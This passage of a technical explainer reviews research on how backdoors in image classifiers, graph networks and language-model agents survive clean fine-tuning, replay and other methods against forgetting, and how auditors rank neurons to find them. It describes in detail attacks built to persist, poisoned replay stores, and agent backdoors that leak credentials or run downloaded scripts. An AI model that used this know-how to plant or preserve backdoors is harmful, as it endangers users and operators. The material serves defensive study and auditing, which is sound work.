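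All three backdoors faded gradually on both datasets, while clean accuracy stayed level. They usually lasted longer if they were planted during initial training. Li and colleagues think full training embeds the trigger more broadly in the network. Greater exposure may also explain the difference, since initial training on CIFAR-10 went through the poisoned data 80 times and an update only five times. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

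More visible triggers lasted longer too, and WaNet, the least visible attack, had the lowest survivability. Poisoning two or five updates in a row generally made the backdoor last longer, but not for every attack and dataset.

Larger drift shortened the backdoor's life because the weights had to move further to keep up with the data. Survivability measured while the marketplace's photographs are changing quickly may therefore be too low for periods when they change more slowly. The experiments also used artificial, perfectly steady drift, unlike the drift in real sellers' photographs.

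Survivability is measured in updates, so how long a backdoor lasts in time depends on the release schedule. Fourteen updates take 14 weeks at the marketplace, but only three and a half days for a model with four releases a day. Updates also differ in size. If Li and colleagues used all 25,000 remaining CIFAR-10 images in batches of 512, each of their updates took about 245 training steps. A backdoor should survive more updates if each one is much smaller.

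### Why more poison can mean a shorter life

Survivability first rose with the poisoning rate, as the theorem predicts, but beyond a certain point it fell, eventually reaching zero for every attack on both datasets. Li and colleagues do not explain the decline.

*Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) offers a likely reason. Fine-tuning backdoored ResNet-18 networks on clean CIFAR-10 images removed most backdoors planted by poisoning 10% or more of the training data, but largely failed at 5% or less. With BadNets at 1%, the attack success rate was still 99.83% after fine-tuning.

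The researchers then plotted the features that reach the network's last layer for a Blend backdoor. At a 10% poisoning rate, the triggered images formed their own cluster, but at 1% they were mixed in with clean images of the attacker's chosen class. Retraining only the last layer can change the label of a separate cluster because nothing in the clean data determines that label. It can't relabel triggered images that sit among clean ones without also misclassifying the clean ones.

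The explanation isn't settled, because the plots cover one attack at two poisoning rates, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found that the rate hardly affected the angle between clean and backdoor gradients. But an auditor who learns that only 1% of an update was poisoned shouldn't assume the backdoor will soon disappear.

### What clean training does to the neurons

For a weight that feeds into a ReLU neuron, the gradient on one example is a product of three factors:

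gradient = (effect of the neuron's output on the loss) × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if it is silent) × (the input that the weight multiplies)

If the neuron outputs zero on every clean example, the middle factor is always zero, so clean training gives its incoming weights no gradient. Its outgoing weights get no gradient either, because they multiply that zero output. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) uses this argument to explain why fine-tuning doesn't always remove a backdoor.

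A shared neuron is active on clean examples, so clean training changes its weights directly and may overwrite the backdoor. In the toy network, clean examples produce no gradient for the connection from the sticker to neuron C, but in a real photograph the pixels that the sticker would cover contain something else, so clean training changes the weights on those pixels too.

A silent neuron can still fade through weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the weight by

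1 − 0.01 × 0.0005 = 0.999995

After 10,000 steps, the weight is 0.999995^10,000 ≈ 0.951 of its original value, a decrease of about 5%. Li and colleagues used these two settings but added momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each step into later ones. In the usual implementation, this makes a steady pull about ten times as strong, so the weight shrinks by about 39% over the same 10,000 steps.

In the toy network, D adds 2 to the output for the knife with the sticker, and it must add more than 0.7 for the knife to pass. D's incoming and outgoing weights both shrink, so its contribution falls at twice the rate of either weight. If nothing else changes, the contribution drops below 0.7 after about 105,000 steps without momentum, or after about 10,500 steps with it, which is about 43 updates of 245 steps each.

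Weight decay is too slow to explain the fastest losses that Li and colleagues saw. At high poisoning rates, backdoors fell below 50% in a single update, but weight decay would shrink a silent neuron's weights by only about 1% in that update.

Changes elsewhere in the network can weaken a backdoor much faster. Suppose clean training raises the weight on K from 1 to 2.5, making the toy classifier stricter about knives. The knife with the sticker now scores 0.2 − 2.25 + 2 = −0.05, and the network rejects it, although D hasn't changed. A less knife-like item with the same sticker, with k = 0.6 and c = 0.2, scores 0.7 and still passes. The attack success rate has fallen, but the trigger rule is still intact. Drift can also make D active on clean data, for instance if sellers start using yellow price tags. D then receives a gradient, and training can weaken D if it causes mistakes.

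The experiments in *Fine-Pruning* fit this account only partly. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the success rate of a traffic-sign backdoor only from 99.1% to 92.1%. It reduced a speech backdoor's success rate from 77% to 43.5% and a face-recognition backdoor's from 100% to 0%, although the face network clearly had neurons that stayed inactive on clean inputs. When the researchers confined the backdoors to neurons that clean inputs also activate, fine-tuning worked much better on the traffic signs (success fell from 89.9% to 41.9%) but slightly worse on speech (78% to 52%).

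Changing a shared neuron's weights doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because the direction of the change matters. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximation for one small clean step:

L_backdoor(after) ≈ L_backdoor(before) − β (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The two g's are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. A clean update weakens the backdoor if their dot product is negative and strengthens it if the product is positive. The starting loss also matters, because a backdoor that works with a wide margin can weaken somewhat before any triggered input gets a different answer. The formula describes a single step, and both gradients change during training.

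### A learning rate that rises and falls

Ordinary fine-tuning often moves the weights too little to remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) traced fine-tuning for four attacks and found that the weights stayed in a region of low backdoor loss, and that moving them further from their starting point helped remove the backdoor. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes a similar finding, that fine-tuning barely changes the size of the weights.

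Training longer at the same learning rate is an inefficient way to remove a backdoor. When Li and colleagues increased each update from 5 passes through the data to 20, survivability fell only slightly in most cases. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 reduced survivability to zero, but after 15 updates accuracy had also fallen from 99% to 91% on MNIST and from 92% to 60% on CIFAR-10.

A slanted triangular schedule, in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero to a peak of 0.5 and then falls back to zero, gave a much better result. The large steps in the middle push the weights away from the backdoored starting point, and the small steps at the end let the model converge on the new data. In most cases survivability dropped to zero, even after several poisoned updates in a row. Accuracy after 15 updates was 99% on MNIST and 91% on CIFAR-10.

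Because the level was 50%, a survivability of zero doesn't prove that a single update erased the backdoor. Stronger evidence comes from *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022), which repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. On CIFAR-10, this cut the attack success rate from 95.4% to 6.9% for BadNets and from 99.7% to 8.2% for Blend, with clean accuracy at 93.7% in the Blend test.

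A model may keep traces of a backdoor even at a rate this low. When Sha and colleagues poisoned a repaired model again, the BadNets backdoor returned to nearly full strength in two passes through the data, while a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, likewise found that models repaired by several other methods quickly relearned their backdoors from a few poisoned examples. This matters for a model that keeps learning, because the same seller can poison a later update.

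The schedule may also erase skills that the new data don't cover. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the same ten classes throughout, and every update included data from all ten. A language model trained on a narrow set of tasks could lose much more.

### Backdoors in continual learners

*Backdoor Attacks Against Incremental Learners* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 continual-learning methods, mainly on a sequence of ten MNIST tasks. Each task shuffles the digits' pixels in a different fixed order. The attacker poisoned one task with a patch trigger, and any wrong answer on a triggered image counted as a successful attack.

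The backdoor spread to tasks the attacker had not poisoned. With one method that replays generated examples, poisoning 5% of the first task reduced accuracy on triggered images to nearly zero in all later tasks. The generator had learned the trigger and reproduced it in its examples. Poisoning the last task reduced accuracy on triggered images in earlier tasks by only about 30%. With elastic weight consolidation, poisoning just 0.1% of the first task reduced average accuracy on triggered images to 14.48%. A method that gives each task a largely separate set of neurons was much less affected.

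These results show that a backdoor can last through nine further tasks, but the test favoured the attacker. The patch looks the same in every task while the digits become unrecognisable from one task to the next, which probably helps the trigger carry over. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the methods forget more of what they learned from these harder images, including the backdoor.

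They also point out that a stream gives the attacker repeated chances. An attacker with a 30% chance of poisoning each of ten tasks has a 97% chance of poisoning at least one. Survivability then determines how long each success lasts. Suppose every weekly update at the marketplace has an independent 2% chance of planting a backdoor. If backdoors survive 14 further updates, the probability that the current checkpoint contains a working one is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%, compared with 2% if they survive none.

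### Language models after clean training

Zhan and colleagues tested how well a backdoor survives the kind of training that developers use to turn a language model into a coding agent. The trigger made the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. The backdoor worked on all the triggered test inputs at first, but after 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates it worked on only 8%, 20% and 7% of them in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%.

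With a threshold of 50%, all three backdoors would count as gone, even though the 7-billion-parameter agent still gave away credentials on one in five triggered inputs. The threshold should therefore depend on how much harm a single success can do. Attackers can also design backdoors to persist, and one such design still had a 74% success rate in the same model after fine-tuning.

In one test with the trigger placed earlier in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The test used 100 inputs, so the increase may be due to chance. Planting the backdoor also cut the number of benchmark tasks this model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, a warning sign that most backdoored models don't show.

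A backdoor planted during initial training can survive updates much better. For *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues at Berkeley, Illinois and Anthropic trained language models of the Qwen3 design from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) of web text, 0.1% of which they poisoned. They then used clean fine-tuning, preference training with DPO and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that write terminal commands. The trigger was either an ordinary-looking type of file path or a rare string of characters, and it was meant to make the agent output a command that downloads and runs a script.

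After all the clean training, the researchers gave each model about 1,000 triggered prompts for each type of trigger and sampled 32 replies to every prompt. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Parameters | Trigger | Prompts with at least one hit in 32 replies | Share of all replies that were hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
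| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 92.7% is the share of prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts. That is consistent with an average success rate per attempt anywhere from 2.9% (92.7% ÷ 32), if each of those prompts produced exactly one success, to 92.7%, if all 32 attempts on each succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the expected share of prompts with at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^32, which is about 93% when p is 8%. The actual average was 50.9%, so the backdoor was strong by both measures.

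Counting any hit makes sense for an attacker who gets many attempts and needs only one to succeed. It also helps an auditor who wants to know whether any trace of a known backdoor remains, since a single reply per prompt would usually miss a backdoor with a 1.8% hit rate. But it overstates the risk of a single run, and the resulting rates can't be compared directly with those that Li and colleagues report for image classifiers. The researchers checked only whether the command appeared in the reply and didn't run it, although an AI judge concluded that 98.5% of a sample of the file-path commands would work.

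The poison clearly caused the behaviour. Models trained on clean text never produced the command, and models poisoned with the same kind of documents produced it in at most 0.06% of replies to the matching rare-string tasks without the trigger. But how long the backdoor lasts depends heavily on how the attacker writes the poisoned documents. With a different style of document, the rate was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rare string still produced at least one hit on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. None of the runs with 250 documents produced any hits after the clean training.

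The rate also rose at one stage of clean training. Straight after pretraining, the largest model produced at least one hit on an average of 30.2% of the file-path prompts, with the three runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The model had not yet learned the chat format that the test used. Clean fine-tuning taught it the format and raised the average to 92.0%. In the run that began at 1.3%, survivability at the 50% level would be zero, even though the backdoor became highly effective after fine-tuning.

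## When methods against forgetting also preserve the backdoor

Ordinary backdoors often fade when engineers keep training on clean data. They may last much longer if the engineers also penalise changes to important weights, replay old examples or give each task its own parameters.

### A penalty on changing old weights

For a single weight w, the total loss under elastic weight consolidation is

L_total(w) = L_new(w) + ½ F (w − w*)²

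Here w* is the weight's old value, and the penalty strength F is its estimated importance multiplied by a setting that the engineers choose. Suppose poisoning set the weight to 2, and the new task alone would bring it to 0, with a loss of ½w² (a curvature of 1). The total loss is lowest where w + F(w − 2) = 0, so

w = 2F / (1 + F)

A penalty strength of 9 leaves the weight at 1.8, while a strength of 0.25 leaves it at 0.4.

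In the dedicated version of the toy network, this could be the weight from the sticker to neuron D. Suppose sellers start using yellow price tags, which activate D on clean photographs and cause mistakes. Clean training then pushes the weight towards 0. The knife with the sticker passes as long as D adds more than 0.7 to the output, so it still passes when the weight is 1.8 but not when it is 0.4.

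The effect also builds up over several updates. If the method always measures the penalty from the weight's latest value and F stays at 9, the weight keeps 90% of its value at every update. The knife passes after nine updates and fails after the tenth, so the survivability is nine. With a strength of 0.25, the survivability is zero.

A weight's importance depends on how sensitive the model's predictions on the old task's data are to it. Suppose 1% of the photographs in the poisoned update showed knives with the sticker, and the rest were half spatulas and half ordinary knives. The standard formula gives the weight from the sticker to D an importance of about 0.0017. The weight that carries kitchen-tool features into neuron C gets about 0.075, 44 times as much, because every clean photograph contributes to it. The penalty therefore gives a dedicated neuron little direct protection. In the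 shared version, the trigger's signal reaches the output through C's outgoing connection. Normal behaviour also needs that connection, so the penalty strongly resists changes to it.

The penalty can help preserve even a backdoor that uses a dedicated neuron, because it limits changes to other weights. When clean training raised the weight on K from 1 to 2.5, the toy network began to reject the knife with the sticker, although D had not changed. With a penalty strength of 9 and the same curvature, the weight on K would rise only to 1.15, and the knife with the sticker would score about 1.17 and still pass.

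An attacker who trains the whole model can also use such a penalty before release. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors*, Pham, Ta and colleagues (2024) first trained an image classifier on poisoned data, favouring flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights barely raise it. They then trained it on clean data, with a continual-learning penalty that kept its weights near the backdoored ones. This second stage imitates the fine-tuning a customer might do later.

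Pham and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model on clean data, then tested models at points on the straight line between its weights before and after fine-tuning. For an ordinary BadNets backdoor, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero along this line, while clean accuracy hardly changed. For the backdoor trained in two stages, the attack success rate stayed high along the whole line. The gradients during clean fine-tuning also remained small, so the weights moved little. This backdoor can last even if the customer uses no method against forgetting.

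### A replay store that still holds the trigger

Replay can keep poisoning a model after the attacker has stopped. Suppose the marketplace saves a random 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs from the week in which the seller uploaded 100 poisoned ones. On average, the store will contain ten poisoned photographs, and the chance that it contains none is about 1 in 40,000. If half of each later update comes from this store, about 0.5% of the photographs in each update will be poisoned for as long as the store keeps them.

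A very small store may, by chance, contain no poisoned photographs. For a random sample of 20, the probability of this is 82%. But if the sample does contain one, it makes up 5% of the replayed data, and the model may see it many times.

If the store contains poisoned photographs, later updates aren't clean even when every new photograph is, so the survivability count can't begin until the engineers have cleaned the store. Deleting the original photographs may not be enough if the system replays generated examples, because the generator may also have learned the trigger, as it had in the experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

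### A module that no later task changes

Giving each task its own parameters can make a backdoor permanent. In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in graph neural networks, which classify a record partly from the records it links to. The trigger is a small subgraph attached to a record. One of the systems they attacked freezes its main network and learns a separate prompt, a small set of trainable numbers, for each task.

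The attacker controlled only the first task's training. The attack success rate stayed at 100% through the last task on all four datasets. No later task changed the first task's prompt, so clean training could not remove the backdoor.

This success rate covers only triggered records from the first task, so it doesn't show that the backdoor spread to other tasks. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that a method that uses largely separate neurons for each task limited the spread. Isolation can therefore confine a backdoor while making it last. It also keeps an auditor's test of a frozen module valid until someone changes the module or the way the system selects it.

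### Backdoors in the neurons a task needs most

If later training leaves important neurons mostly unchanged, they are a good place for an attacker to put a backdoor. Guo and colleagues designed an attack around this idea after measuring how weights change in continual learning. They trained a small network on the five Split MNIST tasks with six methods, repeating each experiment ten times. They then summarised the weight changes between tasks as one score per method.

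The four methods that the paper classes as regularisation averaged 5.46, and the two replay methods averaged 9.21. Elastic weight consolidation scored 3.93. A-GEM, which stores old examples and uses them to constrain each update, scored 9.52. One of the four regularisation methods, XdG, switches on a different set of neurons for each task, so it fits better among the methods with separate parameters.

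They then looked at individual neurons in a ResNet-18 trained with A-GEM on Split CIFAR-10, which divides the ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. After the first task, they used the Fisher measure to select 200 neurons that were important to it, and picked another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the weights of the important neurons changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for the random ones. An appendix plot of what seems to be the same experiment shows changes of 0.30 and 0.90. The important neurons changed less in both cases, but the ratio is about seven in the first and three in the second.

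The important neurons probably change little because later tasks mostly use different ones. The largest overlap between any two tasks was 6.4% of the neurons that either task used. At that overlap, two tasks that each used 200 neurons would share about 24.

An attacker who controls only one task can't observe which neurons will stay stable in later tasks, so the attack selects neurons by their importance to the current task instead. Guo and colleagues report a significant overlap between stable and important neurons but give no figure. In the ResNet-18 experiment, they chose the neurons they call "stable" by importance, so the result shows that important neurons change less on average, but not how many of them are stable.

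Their latent attack, which controls the training of a single task, minimises

L_latent = L_backdoor + ReLU(L_clean − ε)

The second term is zero while the model performs its normal task well enough to keep the clean loss below the threshold ε, so training can concentrate on the backdoor. The attack places the backdoor in neurons that are important to that task.

For each new task, their blind attack, which works through altered training code, minimises

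L_blind = L_clean + λ L_backdoor

where λ sets the weight of the backdoor. It also limits how much this combined loss may rise on each earlier task. The altered code runs throughout training and actively preserves the backdoor, so a high success rate after the last task doesn't show that the backdoor survived clean updates.

The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on Split CIFAR-10, with the backdoor planted in the first task.

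| Method against forgetting | Clean accuracy, no attack | Latent attack: success | Latent attack: clean accuracy | Blind attack: success | Blind attack: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 81% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 86% | 90% | 82% | 95% | 82% |
| XdG | 86% | 82% | 78% | 89% | 81% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 88% | 90% | 83% | 95% | 84% |
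| Deep Generative Replay | 64% | 89% | 63% | 94% | 59% |
| A-GEM | 91% | 93% | 88% | 92% | 88% |

Across all 36 combinations of method, dataset and network, the latent attack succeeded on 82% to 95% of triggered inputs and the blind attack on 85% to 99%. The drop in clean accuracy was not always small. With XdG, the latent attack lowered it by eight percentage points, which a team would probably notice if it had a clean model to compare with.

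Guo and colleagues compared their attacks with older backdoors on only two of the six methods. With Learning without Forgetting, the blind and latent attacks had average success rates of 92% and 90% over the five tasks, while three older backdoors (BadNets, one with a varying trigger, and one with clean labels) averaged between 73% and 75%. The older backdoors weakened as tasks accumulated, so by the end they worked less well than their averages.

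The strongest evidence that placement matters comes from a test that varied only which neurons held the backdoor. The researchers put the same backdoor in either important or random neurons and repeated the test with twenty random seeds. The backdoor loss stayed low through all five tasks when the backdoor was in the important neurons, but rose sharply from the second task on when it was in random ones.

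The latent attack also worked with a physical object as the trigger, succeeding on 86% of photographs with Learning without Forgetting and 82% with Deep Generative Replay. In a language model that learned ten pairs of newsgroup topics, a two-word trigger still worked 85% of the time after the last pair. Two existing defences barely reduced the attack's success. Pruning also harms the model's performance on its task, because the task needs the neurons that carry the backdoor.

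### When all the classes compete

These experiments used the task-incremental setting, so on Split CIFAR-10 the network only had to choose between two classes. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (ICML 2026) reports that the neurons most important to a task do not remain stable in class-incremental learning, where the network must choose among all the classes.

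According to the paper, these networks preserve knowledge of old tasks in the structure of their shallow layers, those closest to the input. The paper's attack, PBTO, ties the trigger to those layers. On every benchmark, PBTO still had a high success rate after the last task, while the representative older attacks lost much of theirs.

In a small network, Guo and colleagues found that five of the six methods changed the earlier layers more than the last hidden layer. This result and the previous one can both hold, because a layer's weights can change considerably while it still separates inputs in much the same way, for example if the next layer changes to match. The settings also differ, so neither result identifies a single place where an auditor should look in every model.

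Li, Zhao and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They adapted the latent attack to graph networks and tested it in both settings, along with eight ordinary graph backdoors and their own attack, BadGCL. Each task had two classes, and the longest sequence had 35 tasks. The table gives the range of success rates after the last task for every system except the one with separate prompts.

| Backdoor | Task-incremental | Class-incremental |
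|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary graph backdoors | 46–69% | 3–7% |
| Latent attack, adapted to graphs | 77–85% | 3–6% |
| BadGCL | 95–100% | 94–100% |

The ordinary backdoors had largely faded in both settings, since 50% is chance level with two classes. The latent attack still clearly worked in the task-incremental setting but had almost no effect in the class-incremental one.

This supports the criticism in the PBTO paper but isn't conclusive. The adapted latent attack also damaged the model. With one replay method on the longest sequence in the class-incremental setting, it reduced clean accuracy from 78% to 39%. A version of the attack designed for graphs might have worked better.

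Competition from classes in other tasks could also explain part of the drop. Suppose a triggered record scores 4 for the attacker's class and 1 for the other class in its task. In the task-incremental setting, the model predicts the attacker's class. In the class-incremental setting, a class from a later task may score 5 and be predicted instead, even though the trigger still raises the attacker's score as much as before. An auditor who knows the trigger should therefore compare both the scores and the final labels with and without it.

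### Clean training that reinforces the backdoor

In Zhan and colleagues' one-step approximation, a clean update strengthens a backdoor when the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions. BadGCL exploits this by choosing a trigger whose gradient tends to vary with the first task's clean gradient. It also keeps the trigger's effect stable as information passes between linked records.

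The paper's argument starts from the difference between the two losses on the first task, written Φ:

L_backdoor(θₜ) = L_clean(θₜ) + Φ(θₜ)

A method against forgetting tries to keep the clean loss on the first task from rising by more than some amount δ. If the difference Φ also stays small, so does the backdoor loss:

L_backdoor(θₜ) ≤ L_clean(θ₁) + δ + Φ(θ₁) + drift

Here θ₁ is the model just after poisoning, and the drift term limits how much Φ can grow as later tasks change the weights. Suppose the clean loss starts at 0.05, the method allows it to rise by 0.10, Φ starts at 0.05 and the drift is 0.10. The backdoor loss is then at most 0.30, so the typical probability of the attacker's class is at least 74%.

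The drift term grows with the total distance the weights move. Li, Zhao and colleagues assume that methods against forgetting keep this distance small, but many small updates can still add up to a large one. The experiments are therefore more convincing than the bound. After 35 tasks in the class-incremental setting, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of triggered records in one system with replay. Clean accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 78.1% without an attack.

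In another test, the researchers repeated the first task later in the sequence, and the attack success rate rose each time. They describe these repeats as benign but also call the repeated task "poisoned", so it is unclear whether clean data alone strengthened the backdoor or the repeated data still contained the trigger.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that clean data can preserve a backdoor. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, they planted a backdoor that made a language model refuse to answer when trigger words followed a request to judge the sentiment of a text. They then fine-tuned the model on clean sentiment data, and later on coding and mathematics data mixed with some clean sentiment examples.

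They compared three kinds of trigger: fixed rare words, words chosen to make the backdoor work well immediately, and words chosen to align the backdoor's gradient with that of the clean sentiment task. They call the third kind P-Trojan.

| Model | Trigger | Success at release | After clean sentiment data | After coding and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Fixed rare words | 100% | 70% | Below 30% |
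| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Chosen for immediate success | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Fixed rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Chosen for immediate success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Fixed rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
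| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Chosen for immediate success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trigger chosen for immediate success is a useful control because it started with a 100% success rate in every model, as P-Trojan did, but then lost most of its effect. A high success rate at release is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

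Cui and colleagues tested how methods against forgetting affect the backdoor by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the P-Trojan backdoor on coding and mathematics in three ways. With ordinary updates and no sentiment data, the attack success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on clean sentiment examples was 81%. Replaying clean sentiment examples kept attack success at 100%, with sentiment accuracy at 88%. Freezing part of the network also kept attack success at 100%, with sentiment accuracy at 95%, but coding accuracy was only 10%, compared with 46% after ordinary updates.

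The replayed examples contained no trigger, so even a carefully cleaned replay store can help preserve a backdoor. But clean replay didn't protect every backdoor. In the smallest model, the success rate of the trigger chosen to work immediately fell from 91% to 15% during training that included clean sentiment examples. Replay seems to preserve a backdoor mainly when it already depends on the skill the engineers are trying to keep.

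But a single measurement of gradient alignment is a poor way to predict whether a backdoor will survive clean training. In the smallest model, the cosine similarity between the clean and backdoor gradients was 0.20 for the fixed rare words and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Both values are positive, so the one-step approximation predicts that clean training would strengthen both backdoors, yet the success rate of the rare-word backdoor fell to 70%. These values compare gradients at the last layer's outputs instead of across all the weights, and alignment can change during training.

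Some backdoors lasted without this alignment. When Cui and colleagues planted one by editing the weights directly, it worked on 49% to 69% of triggered inputs at release and still on 51% to 55% after all the clean training.

After the full sequence of fine-tuning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the P-Trojan backdoor solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model that had never had a backdoor. The other two models showed no such loss. A team without a clean model trained on the same data might blame even this large drop on the fine-tuning.

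### What poisoned data alone can do

Most of these attacks need more access than the marketplace seller has. The latent attack and BadGCL require control over the training of a whole task. Cui et al. and Pham et al. assume that the attacker trains the model before release, and the blind attack alters the training code. These results apply to a company that downloads a checkpoint or training software from a source it can't trust.

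*Attack on Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2025) tested an attacker much more like the seller. The paper studied image classifiers that keep a large pre-trained network frozen and train a shared pool of prompts. For each image, most of these classifiers select the prompts that best match its features. Different suppliers provide the images for different classes, and the attacker is one of the suppliers.

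This attacker altered at most 25 images, left their labels unchanged, and had no access to the victim's model or training process. The attacker wanted the classifier to assign the attacker's class to any image with the trigger, including images from other suppliers. The table shows the attack's average success rate over all tasks after the classifier had learned 200 classes, divided into 5, 10 or 20 tasks.

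| Prompt-based method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| DualPrompt | 99.6% | 99.3% | 96.2% |
| CODA-Prompt | 98.2% | 96.6% | 71.3% |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7% | 94.7% | 93.8% |
| L2P-PGP | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| DualPrompt-PGP | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.0% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most about one percentage point. The attack worked by steering triggered images towards particular prompts. Nguyen, Tran and Ho think CODA-Prompt resisted the attack better because it combines all the prompts in the pool instead of selecting a few, so clean prompts still influence the answer.

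An attacker with access only to data still needed considerable preparation. Before poisoning anything, the attacker tuned the trigger on a substitute classifier, also prompt-based, while repeatedly updating that classifier to imitate continual learning. In the tests, the trigger was also three times as strong as in the poisoned images, so the success rates don't apply to a trigger at its original strength.

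Without this preparation, a data-only backdoor could still fade. On a set of bird photographs divided into five tasks, an older clean-label backdoor ended with a success rate between 10% and 58%, depending on the method and the images used to prepare it. The new attack reached at least 99.9% in the same tests.

A trigger tuned in this way may also fool a model that has no backdoor. An early version of the attack made classifiers that had never seen poisoned data assign 34% to 97% of triggered images to the attacker's class. With such a trigger, a high success rate after many clean updates would not show that a backdoor had lasted. The final version had a 0% success rate on clean classifiers, so its success did depend on the poisoning.

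The PBTO paper also describes an attacker who hides a few altered examples in early training data and prepares the trigger on a substitute model. It presents PBTO as the first persistent, targeted backdoor in class-incremental learning, although Nguyen, Tran and Ho had already demonstrated one in prompt-based systems. The task was probably easier there because the network was frozen and later updates changed only the prompts and the output layer.

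A simple patch lasted without such preparation in Zhong and colleagues' experiments, but those tests favoured the attacker. The older backdoors that Guo and colleagues tested under less favourable conditions faded within a few tasks.

For the marketplace, the replay store is the most immediate concern. A seller can get poisoned photographs into it just by uploading them, and the stored photographs can keep poisoning updates. The seller needs neither a specially designed trigger nor any control over training. If engineers measure how long a backdoor survives under ordinary fine-tuning and later add replay or a penalty, they shouldn't rely on that measurement, because the same backdoor may last longer.

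## Inspecting a model by ranking its neurons

Later updates may not erase a backdoor, so an auditor has to look for it in the current checkpoint. A common approach is to score and rank every neuron, then examine or delete the top-ranked ones. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on downloaded models that no longer change. Neurons are harder to rank in a model that keeps learning, because the model has old skills that the auditor's data may not cover, and its neurons change with every update.

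### Neurons that stay quiet on clean data

The simplest score is a neuron's average activation on clean inputs. In *Fine-Pruning*, the auditor measures this for every neuron in the last convolutional layer, then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The auditor stops when clean accuracy drops by more than a set amount, which was 4% in the experiments. Using this score assumes that the backdoor relies on neurons that contribute little to normal behaviour.

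Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that responded to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that only the backdoor used, so attack success fell while accuracy held steady. Finally, it removed neurons needed for clean inputs, and accuracy fell. An auditor without the trigger can't tell the first two phases apart, because accuracy stays flat through both.

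In the three test networks, attack success dropped sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. By the time pruning stopped, it had fallen from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning the pruned networks on clean data reduced the rate further, to 2% for speech and 29% for traffic signs, and lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points overall.

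Pruning alone failed when the backdoor and clean behaviour used the same neurons. Reducing the speech backdoor's success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, instead of the earlier 4%. The face network's accuracy fell below 23% before its backdoor weakened. Pruning followed by fine-tuning still removed both backdoors.

Some networks have few spare neurons to delete. According to *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), nearly every neuron in a spiking network is essential because the timing of its pulses carries information. Pruning therefore sharply lowers accuracy on clean inputs but barely reduces the attack's success rate.

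### Neurons that react when the weights change

A neuron that is almost inactive on clean data may need only a small change to its weights and bias to become active. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, changed each neuron's weights and bias by up to a fixed percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one under the same limit. They also assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class, although no image contained the trigger.

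Their method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies its incoming weights. All the masks start at 1. The auditor then leaves the weights alone and trains only the masks, to minimise

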